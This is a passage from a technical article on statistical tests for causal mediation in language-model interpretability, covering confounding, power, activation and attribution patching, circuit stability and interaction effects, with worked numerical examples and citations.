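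Kumaran and colleagues state that their causal interpretation assumes no unmeasured confounding between steering and abstention. That assumption is safe because the experimenters chose the steering strength. The analyst must also assume that the mediator and outcome have no common causes beyond the measured covariates. This second assumption is doubtful because randomising the exposure does not randomise the mediator, as Cui, Yang and Yang (2026) stress in *Power and sample size calculations for causal mediation analysis*. The analysis also requires positivity, meaning that every value of the mediator is possible in each arm at every value of the covariates.

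### Toxic replies and the topic of the prompt

An earlier study, *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024), used internal activations as mediators and tried to deal with confounding. It looked for the parts of a language model responsible for toxic replies. The exposure was the prompt, the mediator was the activation of one multilayer perceptron (MLP, a block of neurons between attention layers), and the outcome was whether GPT-4 labelled the reply toxic. The study treated the conversation's topic as a confounder. For example, a component that responds to politics might look responsible for toxicity only because political prompts draw more toxic replies.

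Fotouhi and colleagues recorded two small models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini, completing prompts from a toxicity dataset. About 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and about 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's were toxic. A clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into three topics. The researchers estimated how toxicity would change if an MLP received the activation from a different prompt, but they never made such a change. They calculated the estimate by reweighting the recorded prompts rather than regressing the outcome on the mediator.

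After Fotouhi and colleagues adjusted for topic, the estimated effects were spread more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. They concluded that toxicity is less localised than an unadjusted analysis suggests. The result shows that attributions based on recorded data depend on the choice of covariates, but it does not show which attribution is right. They did not disable the MLPs they had identified to see whether toxicity falls, an obvious check that they left for future work.

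The adjustment for topic is also modest. The three topics had similar toxicity rates in Bloomz (8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5%), and the topic can affect the reply only through the text of the prompt. Adjusting for it therefore amounts to comparing prompts on the same topic. This is a sensible choice of exposure, but other content of the prompt still affects many components at once.

The weights also have a positivity problem. They depend on how likely a prompt is given the activation it produced, but Fotouhi and colleagues point out that the activation is a deterministic function of the prompt. Given the full activation, most other prompts are impossible, so the weights become extreme. To make it more plausible that different prompts could share an activation, Fotouhi and colleagues reduced the prompts and activations to 25 numbers each. This makes the estimates more stable, but they now describe a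 compressed summary of the MLP rather than the activation that later layers receive.

### Why a consistent head makes link b hard to estimate

The same difficulty arises in the linear model. If swapping the name changes the output of head 9.9 by nearly the same amount on every prompt, M is almost a function of X. The data then provide little basis for separating M's effect on the model's output from X's. Statisticians call two predictors that vary together in this way collinear.

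Write σ_u and σ_v for the standard deviations of the errors u and v in the equations for M and Y. With n prompts, half of them baseline and half changed, the standard errors of the two links are approximately

s_a = 2σ_u/√n

s_b = σ_v/(σ_u√n)

When σ_u is smaller, the estimate of a is more precise and the estimate of b is less precise. Suppose the earlier hypothetical head, with a = 4 and b = 0.5, is tested with σ_v = 2 and n = 400 prompts. If σ_u = 1, a lies 40 standard errors from zero and b lies 5, and the joint significance test detects the head almost every time. If σ_u = 0.2, a lies 200 standard errors from zero and b lies only 1, and the test detects the head only 17% of the time, even though its effect is the same. The researcher would then need 10,000 prompts for b to lie 5 standard errors from zero again.

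The problem also arises outside linear regression. For mediators that are either on or off, Cui and colleagues derive the variance of an estimator that reweights observations. One factor in their formula measures how much the reweighting inflates the variance. This factor is 1.17 if a head is on for 40% of baseline prompts and 60% of changed prompts, but 18 if it is on for 5% and 95%.

Psychologists face the same problem when they use a manipulation check as a mediator. A manipulation check measures whether an experimental treatment had its intended immediate effect, so it should closely follow the treatment. In the simulations in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, when collinearity was low, the detection rate for the indirect effect rose with the strength of the link between mediator and outcome. When the treatment was strong and the check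 was accurate, the detection rate no longer varied systematically with the strength of that link.

### The variation that remains is confounded

A researcher could increase σ_u by using more varied prompts, but the extra variation would come from the rest of the prompt, such as the names, the objects or the template, rather than from randomization. Those parts also affect other heads that influence the output, so the errors u and v would be correlated.

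Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a layer whose activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may play no part in the refusal if an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

If u and v have a correlation of only 0.1, the estimate of b is wrong by 0.1 × σ_v/σ_u. For the hypothetical head above, whose true b is 0.5, the error is 0.2 if σ_u = 1 and 1.0 if σ_u = 0.2. A more consistent head therefore makes the estimate of b both less precise and more biased.

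The bias shifts T_b by about 0.1 × √n, whatever the value of σ_u. With 400 prompts the shift is 2, so a test of b at the 5% level rejects about 52% of the time even if b is zero. With 10,000 prompts the shift is 10, and the test almost always rejects. If a is strong, the joint-significance test has the same false rejection rate. Generating more prompts increases power, but with recorded data it also makes a false positive more likely.

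The indirect-effect test can have more power than the test of the total effect, but Loeys, Moerkerke and Vansteelandt (2015), in *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, argue that this added power comes with a risk of bias from unmeasured common causes of the mediator and outcome. The test of the total effect does not have this weakness when the experimenter sets X.

### A head that no later layer reads

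Suppose that head 2 copies head 1 with some noise, and that later layers read only head 1:

M1 = X + u

M2 = M1 + e

Y = 0.5·M1 + v

Let u, v and e be independent, with standard deviations 1, 1 and 0.5. Since the network is deterministic, e stands for prompt content that affects head 2 but not the output. A researcher records 400 prompts, half of them baseline, and tests head 2 by regressing M2 on X and regressing Y on both X and M2.

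Link a is real, because head 2 does respond to the exposure. Its estimate is about 1 with a standard error of 0.11, so T_a is about 8.9. Link b is absent, but the regression estimates it as

0.5 × σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_e²) = 0.5 × 1/1.25 = 0.4

with a standard error of 0.046, so T_b is about 8.7. Both links are overwhelmingly significant, and even the Sobel statistic is 6.2. Head 2 appears to carry an indirect effect of 0.4, which is 80% of what head 1 really carries. As with the S-inhibition heads and name movers, the head that matters confounds the other one's link to the output.

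Patching head 2 changes nothing because no later layer uses its output, so its NIE and PIE are exactly zero on every prompt. Patching the baseline activation into head 1 lowers the score by 0.5 on average.

If the researcher also records head 1 and includes it in the regression, the coefficient of head 2 is correctly estimated as close to zero. This works only because the copy is noisy enough. If the standard deviation of e were 0.05 instead of 0.5, both heads' coefficients would have standard errors of about 1, twice the true value of b, and the researcher could not tell from four hundred prompts which head the later layers read.

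*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses a pattern-recognition task to test separately three things that this regression does not distinguish: whether a head's output represents the pattern, whether restoring the head should make the correct answer more likely, and whether removing a growing set of such heads changes the model's behaviour. Head 2 could pass the first test but would fail the other two.

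### How often papers state their assumptions

Identification assumptions are the conditions under which data determine a causal effect. The regressions above assume, among other things, that u and v are independent. Patching has different assumptions, for example that the intervention does not switch on a normally inactive backup component. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined whether interpretability papers state such assumptions.

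Lin and Liu first coded ten well-known papers. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a validation metric, such as the change in the logit difference after patching, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions it relied on, and three more did so partially. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and a single coder classified them, so the counts do not estimate how common the practice is.

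One of the ten is Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification. Lin and Liu criticise it for not addressing the possibility that patching activates parallel pathways. This criticism seems harsh, because Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name mover heads, which are an example of such a pathway.

Two coders then classified 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. They judged that 19 papers substituted validation for identification if disagreements were settled by a strict rule, and 26 if they were settled by a permissive one. However, the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper contains such a section, so the finding of 0 out of 30 adds little to the earlier 0 out of 10. Agreement between the coders was also low, at 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions and 0.43 for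 substitution, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Joshi and colleagues conducted a larger audit of a related problem, how strongly papers word their claims. They sorted 186 claims from 50 papers into associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on a particular prompt. They found that 53.5% of the claims could be read as a stronger kind than the method supports, or 47.0% when they treated conventional phrases more leniently. Their scheme counts "mediates" as a claim about an intervention, so a paper that used the word for a result based only on recorded activations would be counted as overstating it.

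Language models did the coding, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.56 for the strength of a claim and 0.66 for the strength of a method. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and found that 84% needed no correction. The scheme may also be too strict about activation patching, which it classes as evidence about interventions only, although patching a deterministic network reveals the counterfactual for each prompt. Joshi and colleagues say their figures measure the risk of misreading and should not count as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

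### Direct use of the tests is still a proposal

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the joint-significance test, or any of the calibrated composite-null tests, to attention heads, neurons or features. Both mediators in Kumaran and colleagues' study would pass the joint-significance test, but they summarise the network's output and are not components of it.

Interpretability researchers use other formal tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) develops tests for whole circuits, meaning sets of components that together perform a task. One possible null hypothesis is that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour less faithfully than 90% of random circuits. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports p-values for individual heads, from tests of whether a head's activity differs from random noise. A head could pass that test without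 responding to the exposure or affecting the output.

The closest alternative measures mediation by setting activations directly. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) examines whether four later heads carry the effect of an earlier one. The experimenters set the earlier head's output to zero and measured how much the model's predictions worsened, then repeated this while holding the four later heads at their original outputs. The fraction of the worsening that disappears is the fraction those heads carry. For the objects most dimmed by dust, this fraction was 3.0%, with an interval from −0.6% to 6.4%.

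For four control heads, the fraction was −4.1%, with an interval from −5.1% to −3.2%. Holding any head fixed alters the computation, so a test of whether the fraction is zero would have rejected even for these heads, which nothing had marked as mediators. Comparing candidates with controls is therefore more informative than comparing them with zero.

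## Intervention studies: setting the component directly

Estimates of link b from recorded activations are often imprecise and confounded. In activation patching, the researcher sets the head's value, so no other head can influence it, and reruns the network to see how the later layers respond. Patching also changes the statistical problem, because it measures the effect through both links at once.

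### One mean instead of two links

Noising gives one difference d_i for each prompt pair, the unpatched score minus the patched one, and the NIE is the mean of these differences over all prompts. "No mediation" now means that a single mean is zero, and an ordinary t test can handle that. It divides the average difference d̄ by its standard error, where s_d is the standard deviation of the n differences:

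T_d = d̄ / (s_d/√n)

At level 0.05, the test rejects when |T_d| exceeds 1.96. The same test works for the PIE if the researcher denoises, though the two versions can lead to different conclusions about the same head.

The composite null causes trouble when researchers estimate a and b separately. In a patched run, the network multiplies the two links, so each d_i is already the effect through both links on one prompt pair. The average of many of these differences is approximately normal around the true mean, and if that mean is zero, this holds whichever link is responsible. As long as the differences vary, the size of the test is close to 5% in large samples, even at the double null.

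In the linear model, each unit of M adds b to the score on every prompt, so d_i = b(M(1) − M(0)) for that pair. Both d̄ and s_d contain the factor b, which cancels, so T_d equals the t statistic for link a, apart from its sign, and link b adds no sampling error. A regression on 400 recorded prompts detects the very consistent head from the previous section (a = 4, b = 0.5, σ_u = 0.2) only 17% of the time. If the researcher arranges the same prompts as 200 pairs and patches the head, d̄ lies about 200 standard errors from zero.

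The cancellation has a drawback. A head with b = 0.0005 would be exactly as significant as one with b = 0.5.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested a single mean effect for each attention head. The prompts contained examples of a three-word pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the model had to complete the last one. For 200 prompt pairs per condition, Wessel replaced each head's output with its output on a matched prompt and recorded the change in a logit difference. Wessel then flipped the sign of each pair's score at random, recomputed every head's average and recorded the largest, repeating this 5,000 times. A head passed if its real average exceeded 95% of these maxima, a rule that also corrects for the number of heads. In Gemma 2 2B, 29 of the 208 heads passed when the prompts contained ten examples.

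Flipping signs avoids assuming normality, but Wessel's version tests only for positive averages, so it could not find a head that works against the right answer, as GPT-2's negative name movers do. It also applies one threshold in logits to all heads. The most variable heads determine that threshold, so a head with a small but very steady effect can fall below it.

### When the component never moves

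The t test cannot be computed if every difference is exactly zero, because T_d is then zero divided by zero. This happens wherever GPT-2's architecture rules out one of the links, such as at the words before the swapped name.

No test is necessary in such a case. If the architecture forces the zeros, the NIE is zero for every possible prompt. Zeros that are only observed still limit how common an effect can be. If a share p of prompts has a non-zero effect, a sample of n prompts misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 500 zeros in a row, the researcher can be 95% confident that the effect is non-zero on fewer than 0.6% of prompts.

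A component that acts on only a few prompts is harder to judge. Suppose k of n differences have the same non-zero value and the rest are zero. If k is small compared with n, T_d is close to √k, whatever the size of the effect. Four such prompts out of 100 give T_d = 2.03, which is significant. But if positive and negative effects were equally likely, four non-zero differences would all have the same sign one time in eight, so the t test rejects the null too easily here. A two-sided sign-flip test gives p = 0.125 for four such prompts and reaches significance only with six, where p = 0.031.

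### Two experiments, two links

The null is composite again when researchers test the two links in separate experiments. They might use one set of prompts to show that a component's activation differs between inputs, and another to show that ablating or steering the component changes the output. They then conclude that the component carries information from input to output. This conclusion is true only if both links exist, so the joint-significance test is appropriate, with each experiment testing one link. If the experiments use different prompts, the two statistics are independent, and the test's size at the double null is again 0.25%.

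Even two real links do not guarantee a mediated effect. Let a_i be the change in the component's activation on prompt i, and b_i the effect of one unit of activation on the score for that prompt. When the score responds linearly to the activation on each prompt, the NIE is the mean of the products:

mean of a_i·b_i = (mean of a_i)·(mean of b_i) + covariance of a_i and b_i

Two separate experiments estimate only the two means on the right. Suppose a head moves by 2 units on half the prompts, where later layers do not use it, and does not move on the other half, where each unit would add 1 to the score. The mean movement is 1 and the mean effect per unit is 0.5. With enough prompts, both experiments will detect a nonzero mean and together suggest an effect of 0.5, even though patching does not change the score on any prompt.

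The two experiments can also miss a real effect. If a_i and b_i are both +1 on half the prompts and both −1 on the other half, each mean is zero and neither experiment detects an effect, even though the mediated effect a_i b_i is 1 on every prompt. Patching measures these products directly, so it gives the correct answer in both cases.

Ablation is also weak evidence of which input difference a component responds to. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models and ablated each circuit on every task. For circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. With a second extraction method, the gap was 5.4 points. Many of the components were important to the model in general, so a drop in one task's accuracy after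 ablating them would not show that they carry information specific to that task.

Researchers can avoid the gap between experiments by intervening twice in one run. Wessel averaged the output of each of the 29 significant heads over prompts with ten examples, summed the averages, and injected a scaled copy of the sum into prompts with no examples. Accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 1% to 86%. When Wessel injected the same vector and also set nine later "retrieval" heads to zero, accuracy was 13%. The 73-point difference is a single contrast on the same kind of prompt, so an ordinary test applies to it.

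This supports a path from the vector through the retrieval heads more strongly than two separate results would. Its weakness is that the experiment did not compare removing the retrieval heads with removing nine other heads. The retrieval heads help produce the answer word, so removing them might block the answer whatever route the information took.

### Attribution patching multiplies the links on each prompt

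Patching needs a separate run for every component and prompt. For the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small and 500 prompt pairs, that is over 18 million patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all of them from one backward pass per pair, the calculation that networks also use in training to find how the output would respond to a small change in each activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the estimate as the gradient times the change in activation. For noising, this is

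g_i = (slope of Y with respect to M on the changed prompt) × (M(1) − M(0))

For each prompt, the slope is link b and the activation change is link a. Attribution patching multiplies the two links, as the Sobel test does with âb̂, but it multiplies them before averaging over prompts. The average therefore includes the covariance term. Neither factor has sampling error, and the hypothesis again concerns a single mean.

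However, that mean is the average attribution, which can differ from the NIE because the slope describes very small changes, while a patch can be large. Suppose the score equals M up to M = 2 and stays at 2 beyond that, and that M is 4 on the changed prompt and 0 on the baseline. Patching the baseline value into the changed prompt's run lowers the score from 2 to 0. The slope at M = 4 is zero, so the attribution computed there is zero. At M = 0, the slope is 1 and the change in M is 4, so the attribution is 4, twice the true effect.

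*AtP* (2024) documented this kind of saturation in attention, and also cancellation, in which a component's direct effect on the output can be much larger than its total effect because later layers undo most of it. In one missed case, the direct effect was 5.35 times the total, so the effect through later layers must have been −4.35 times the total. Overstating the effect through later layers by 23% would be enough to bring the estimate to zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two methods on the connections between components. The attributions explained only 27% of the variance in the patching effects and were about twice as large on average.

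More recently, Zhang and Wang measured the error in attribution across 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. They traced most of it to curvature in the layers after the component. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect on indirect object identification but ranked only 27th by attribution, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Their correction adds the second-order term of the expansion, which requires another backward pass, and it moved the head up to 12th. The correction can also overshoot. For the same task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and they had to split the patch into several small steps to bring the error below 22%.

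A larger sample does not remove this error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a component's errors tend to have the same sign from prompt to prompt, so they persist in the average. With enough prompts, a t test on attributions can therefore reject the null with near certainty for a component whose NIE is zero.

Their remedy is to patch on a few prompts and use the discrepancy there to correct the average for all the others:

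estimated NIE = average of g_i over N prompts + average of (d_i − g_i) over m other prompts

On factual completion, these corrections cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. Using only the few exact measurements gave errors 6 to 15 times larger than those of the corrected estimates.

The corrected estimate also permits a valid test if the m prompts are a random sample from the same distribution. Its standard error is the square root of σ_g²/N + σ_e²/m, where σ_g and σ_e are the standard deviations of the attributions and of the discrepancies. Suppose σ_g = 1, σ_e = 0.3, N = 10,000 and m = 100. The standard error is then 0.032, about what 1,000 patched prompts would give if the patching effects also had a standard deviation of 1. Zhang and colleagues warn that the correction can be harmful if the measurements are unrepresentative. Patching only where the attribution is large would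 produce unrepresentative measurements.

### When low power is a real concern

The conservativeness of a two-experiment test matters most when prompts are few or expensive, or when the threshold is strict.

Suppose each experiment uses 50 handwritten prompts, and each link has an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Each experiment then has a 56% chance of being significant, and there is a 32% chance that both are. A Bonferroni correction for 144 heads lowers these chances to 7% and 0.5%. An 80% chance that both are significant requires about 115 prompts per experiment when testing one head, and about 256 when correcting for 144. Testing that many prompts is easy when the outcome is a logit difference in GPT-2, but not when people have to grade long answers.

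The single-mean test avoids the composite null, but it still needs enough prompts on which the behaviour occurs, which is a problem when the behaviour is rare. Wessel kept only prompt pairs that the model answered correctly. On a harder task, where the model had to apply an alphabetical rule to letters, one condition had four valid pairs when the prompt held two examples and none when it held one. Four pairs have only 16 possible combinations of signs, so a one-sided sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 1/16 (0.0625), and no head could pass at the 5% level, however large its effect.

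### Testing for a minimum effect

The opposite problem arises when prompts are easy to generate, because with enough of them even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. Suppose a head has an average difference of 0.02 over 10,000 prompt pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.005 and T_d = 4, but the head carries only about 0.3% of the total effect of 7.1 in the running example.

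A more useful null hypothesis is that the effect is no larger than some minimum δ, in either direction. The researcher rejects it if the whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond that minimum:

d̄ − 1.96·s_d/√n > δ, or d̄ + 1.96·s_d/√n < −δ

In large samples, this test falsely rejects for a negligible head at most 5% of the time, even as more prompts are added. With δ = 0.07, or about 1% of the total effect, the head above is far from significant. For a head with a true effect of 0.15 and the same standard deviation, 80% power requires about 306 prompt pairs, compared with 87 for the test against zero.

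The same minimum lets a researcher show that an effect is negligible, which failing to reject a null of zero does not show. The null is now that the effect is at least δ in size, and the researcher rejects it if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. Two one-sided tests must both reject, so the procedure needs no correction, for the same reason that joint significance needs none. The head in the example has an interval from 0.012 to 0.028, so its effect is significant but also demonstrably smaller than 1% of the total.

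The researcher must choose δ before looking at the results. It can be a percentage of the total effect, which is easy to interpret, or the effect of control components, as in the astronomy study. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of components outside it, matched in number and type. In a study of single heads, the researcher can patch both the candidate and a control on each prompt, then apply the single-mean test to the paired differences.

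### Watching the results as they come in

All of these intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. Researchers who check the result after every batch and stop as soon as it is significant will reject a true null too often. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the false-positive rate is about 14%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason. In a minimum-effect test, the researcher can continue until the lower end of the interval is above the minimum, which supports the claim that the effect exceeds it.

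The estimand (the quantity to estimate) must be the mean of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions. For patching, Asiaee uses recovery, the share of the behaviour that returns when the researcher restores a set of heads on the baseline prompt. This is Zhang and Nanda's normalised score, except that Asiaee sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Asiaee builds the sequences in two ways. The Hoeffding version uses only the sample size and the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1. To remain valid at every sample size, it divides the 5% error allowance among them, giving sample size n a share proportional to 1/n². After 2,000 samples the estimate has a margin of 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a Hoeffding interval computed once, at a sample size fixed in advance.

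The betting version also takes advantage of the scores' low variance. For each candidate value of the mean, it tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1. Each new score multiplies the capital by 1 + stake × (score − candidate). If the candidate is the true mean, the bets are fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval consists of the candidates whose capital is still below 20.

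Asiaee applied both versions to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with up to 2,000 samples.

| Heads | Mean recovery | Samples to establish 0.90, betting | Samples to establish 0.90, Hoeffding | Samples to establish 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | not reached | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | not reached | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
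| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

A rough calculation explains the figure of 102 samples. The scores of the 13-head circuit average 0.972, and the largest stake is 0.5. At that stake, each sample tested against the candidate value 0.90 multiplies the capital by about 1 + 0.5 × 0.072 = 1.036, so the capital reaches 20 after about 85 samples. The other 17 or so are needed because the stake takes time to build up. Hoeffding's version needs 18 times as many samples because it allows for scores that vary across the whole range from 0 to 1.

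These results show that restoring sets of heads together gives high recovery on one family of prompts. The small differences between circuits need a separate test, which Asiaee would base on paired differences.

### A clipped score cannot test for no effect

Cutting the recovery off at 0 and 1 makes the guarantees possible, but it can make the null hypothesis of zero mean recovery false even when the component has no average effect. Suppose restoring a head raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, so that the uncut recovery is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The cut replaces the negative values with zero, which raises the mean to 0.1/√(2π), or about 0.04. The cut scores have a standard deviation of 0.058, so with 100 prompts the mean lies almost seven standard errors above zero, and a test of "mean recovery is zero" would reject nearly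 every time.

A head that lowers the score on every prompt gets a recovery of exactly zero, the same as a head that is not connected to the output.

A researcher testing for no effect should use the t test on the uncut differences. If the score must be bounded, cutting it at −1 and 1 treats both signs alike and keeps the null value at zero as long as the distribution is symmetric. For Asiaee's claims about recoveries above 0.90, the cut at zero matters little unless some prompts have large negative values. The cut at 1 could matter more, because it hides cases where the restored heads push the score beyond its normal value. Restoring name movers without the negative name movers might do that.

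### Early tests of whole circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* brought formal tests to circuits in 2024. Its minimality test looks for unnecessary connections, or edges, by measuring the average absolute change in the score across prompts when an edge is removed. This average is positive even when the changes cancel, so zero would be a poor null value here too. The test instead compares the edge with control edges, which lie on random paths that the researchers added to the circuit and presumed irrelevant. It counts the edge as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing a control edge. This amounts to a minimum-effect test in which the control edges set the minimum.

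Two stricter tests evaluate the circuit as a whole. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit outperforms the full model about half the time, within a margin of 10 percentage points. The independence test checks whether the model's scores with the circuit removed are unrelated to the full model's scores. Both take the desirable property as the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject it. A small sample makes passing easier, and the study did not measure how often a defective circuit would pass. If the equivalence test had instead taken a difference beyond the margin as the null, a circuit would have needed evidence of equivalence to pass.

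Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. The circuits for indirect object identification and for comparing years passed none, and removing about 20% of the first circuit's edges or about 50% of the second's caused little loss of faithfulness.

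The easier sufficiency test compares a circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to support the claim that it is more faithful than 90% of random circuits. All four circuits passed against random circuits of moderate size, but a random set of edges is easy to beat.

### Significant edges, unstable circuits

These tests take the circuit as given. Researchers have since examined how much the circuit changes when they repeat the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's importance as the mean of its patching effects over a distribution of prompts, which is also the quantity used in the single-mean test. They patched every edge in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. For attributions, it often exceeded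 the mean.

This variability, which they describe as high, does not prevent researchers from detecting an edge. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts is 20 standard errors from zero. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average is still 10 standard errors from zero. The variability causes problems when researchers rank the edges and keep those above a cut-off. Take two edges with true means of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of half its mean. If their estimates are independent, a sample of 100 prompts will rank them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Edges near the cut-off therefore move in and out of the circuit from sample to sample, although all of them are highly significant.

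Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and extracted a circuit from each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

Changing the method had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two ways of computing and averaging attributions gave circuits for comparing years with an index of 0.086. The circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three. For indirect object identification, the lowest index was 0.071, from circuits of 6 and 9 edges that shared one. This second comparison deserves less weight because both circuits gave a different answer from the model on roughly 70% of prompts, and it is unsurprising that the choice among circuits that do not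 work is unstable. The circuits for comparing years differed from the model on only about 20% of prompts, so their lack of overlap is more troubling.

Méloux and colleagues advise researchers to report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend varying the baseline and the settings.

A model's computation can be stable even when the circuits extracted from it vary. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. Circuits extracted with words from the same frequency band had average Jaccard indices between 0.385 in the largest model and 0.795 in the smallest. Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less, by 0.013 to 0.032. Edges that appeared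 specific to one band recurred in all three extractions only 1% to 2% of the time. Adding these edges to those common to all bands improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own band.

The extraction method had apparently selected among interchangeable routes. A researcher who took the circuits at face value would have reported a separate mechanism for rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their methods could find real specialisation by training small models on a task with two rules that used different components. The methods did find differences in those models.

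Stability also depends on the size of the units. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured the share of each circuit made up of units that appeared for at least half the prompts. The median share was 88.6% for heads and MLPs but 3.9% for individual neurons. A neuron's average effect may therefore come from a minority of prompts, which is when the t test needs the most care. The circuits also depended on the attribution method. Two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while one of those methods' circuits for different tasks had an index of 0.56.

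Membership in an extracted circuit is therefore a poor substitute for testing the component itself. To find out whether head 9.9 carries an effect, a researcher can patch that head on fresh prompts and report the mean difference with its interval, whether or not a search algorithm selected the head.

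## Intervention studies: effects that depend on the rest of the network

The effect of patching head 9.9 depends on which prompt the rest of the network is processing. With three random names as the baseline, the head's PIE is 2.575 and its NIE is 0.294. The linear model used so far cannot represent this difference, because each unit of M adds b to the score whatever the value of X.

### An interaction term in the linear model

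To allow for the gap, we add the product of X and M to the outcome equation, with its own coefficient d:

M = m0 + aX + u

Y = c0 + cX + bM + dXM + v

Each unit of M now adds b to the score on the baseline prompt and b + d on the changed prompt. The exposure still moves M by a on average, so

PIE = ab

NIE = a(b + d)

INT = NIE − PIE = ad

The rest of the total effect, c + d·m0, is the effect of changing the prompt while the head keeps its baseline activation. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, split it into c and d·m0. Their split makes sense when M = 0 means that the mediator is absent, but an activation of zero usually doesn't mean that.

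All three effects are still products, so each has a composite null, and the tests that Miles and Chambaz discuss still apply. In a test of the NIE, the t statistic for b + d replaces the one for b. But the nulls now differ. If a is non-zero, b = 1 and d = −1, the head has a PIE and no NIE. A claim that a head mediates a behaviour is therefore incomplete without stating which prompt the rest of the network was processing. A researcher can claim an effect in both conditions if both tests reject at the 5% level, or in at least one condition if either test rejects at the 2.5% level.

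A regression that omits the interaction tests neither effect, because it estimates a single slope for M, which is a weighted average of b and b + d. With equal numbers of baseline and changed prompts and the same spread of M in each, that average is b + d/2. If we choose units so that a = 1 for head 9.9, then b = 2.575 and b + d = 0.294, and the regression would give an indirect effect of about 1.43. When d = −2b, the estimate is zero even though the head has effects of equal size and opposite sign in the two conditions.

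Including the term has a price. Each slope now rests on half the prompts, so its standard error is √2 times as large. The standard error of d is twice that of the single slope, so detecting an interaction as large as b takes about four times as many prompts as detecting b in the simpler model. Patching avoids this cost, because the four runs give the interaction for each prompt pair:

INT_i = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

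The single-mean test then applies to the INT_i directly.

### Interaction as curvature

Vaidvanathan and colleagues trace the interaction to the layers after the component. Where a head writes to the residual stream, the total is the head's output plus everything that bypasses the head. Changing the prompt changes the head's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. The four runs pair the old or new head output with the old or new bypass, so their totals form the corners of a parallelogram. The later layers convert each total into a score.

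Suppose for simplicity that δ_M and δ_B are single numbers. The head's effect is the slope of the score added up along δ_M. The PIE uses the slopes along one side of the parallelogram and the NIE uses those along the opposite side. INT is the difference between them, and it depends on how fast the slope changes as the bypass moves. That rate is the second derivative, or curvature, so

INT = δ_M × (average curvature over the parallelogram) × δ_B

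For real activations, which are lists of numbers, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives.

If the later layers are affine, meaning that they apply fixed weights and add a constant, their slope is the same everywhere, so the curvature and INT are both zero however far the head and the bypass move. INT is also zero if the head or the bypass does not move, or if the later layers process the two separately and add the results.

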